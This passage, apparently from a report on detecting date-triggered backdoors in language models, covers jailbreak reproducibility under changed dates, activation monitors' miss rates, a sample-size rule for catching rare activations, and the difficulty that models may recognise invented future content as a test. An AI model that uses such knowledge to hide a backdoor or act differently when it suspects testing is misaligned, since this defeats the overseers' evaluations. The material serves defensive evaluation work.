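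Recording the date is especially useful when a tester finds a suspicious answer. The researchers reran 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts that had got Llama 3.2-3B to produce harmful answers it should refuse. With the original stated date, every answer was identical to the first. On each of eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% of the jailbreaks still worked, and only 2.5% failed on all eight. An unusual answer that disappears the next day may return when the tester restores the original date.

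The same experiments show that a change in behaviour is not enough to establish a backdoor. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether a model answered correctly for a median of 6.6% of questions, and moving the date by one day changed it for 4.3%. Ordinary sensitivity to the date could therefore alter 430 to 660 results in 10,000 questions, far more than the 68 activations in the example. Testers need to look for particular kinds of harmful behaviour and compare how often they occur with the rate in a trusted model or an earlier version.

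The pattern over time can also help distinguish a backdoor from noise. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date in 2024 and found no consistent trend in accuracy. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. Two models' scores on the same questions moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. A harmful behaviour that becomes steadily more common as the content gets later would look quite different.

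Monitors that read a model's activations need the same checks. Zahran and colleagues trained classifiers to flag harmful prompts from the activations of Llama 3.2-3B, keeping the stated date fixed. The classifiers missed 2.4% of harmful prompts at that date, compared with 3.7% to 4.4% at dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January. The researchers did not vary the period of the content, so its effect on such monitors is unknown.

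### How many conversations a test needs

If a backdoor activates at rate *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no activation in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

for small *p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons the same rule in reverse: after *n* operations without a particular complication, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30.

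| Situation | Rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one activation |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, on the intended date | 2.7% | 110 |
| Main example, 6 months before | 0.68% | 440 |
| Main example, 1 year before | 0.11% | 2,600 |
| Stories set in the future, at any time | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Bias and spread of 3 months, 6 months before | 0.04% | 7,400 |

These are minimum numbers. A tester may dismiss a single odd reply as an accident, and a 95% chance of at least three activations requires about 6.3/*p* conversations, or 920 at the rate in the second row. If the tester's checks detect only half of the activations, all of the numbers double. A thousand versions of one prompt also provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated conversations, because they may all contain, or lack, the same clue.

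Choosing the test content carefully is more efficient than adding conversations. If every test conversation had usable clues, *c* would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the number of conversations needed six months before the intended date would fall from 440 to about 130. If those clues also pointed to a date two years past the threshold, the formula would predict a 91% activation rate, so a few conversations would be enough.

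Letting the model write freely is a much less efficient way to find a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 undirected outputs from a model with a known backdoor was related to the backdoor, and that this output would not have activated it.

Testing with content from the future is difficult mainly because testers have to invent it. A model may treat an invented news report as fiction, as an early version of Gemini 3 did with genuine articles from 2025, or may conclude that it is being tested. A backdoor that stays inactive in such a test could still activate on real news. Real reports published after the model's cutoff avoid part of this problem, but they can only test for trigger dates that have already passed. While a model remains in service, developers can repeat the tests with new material and, where their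 privacy rules allow, look for the same behaviour in samples of real conversations.
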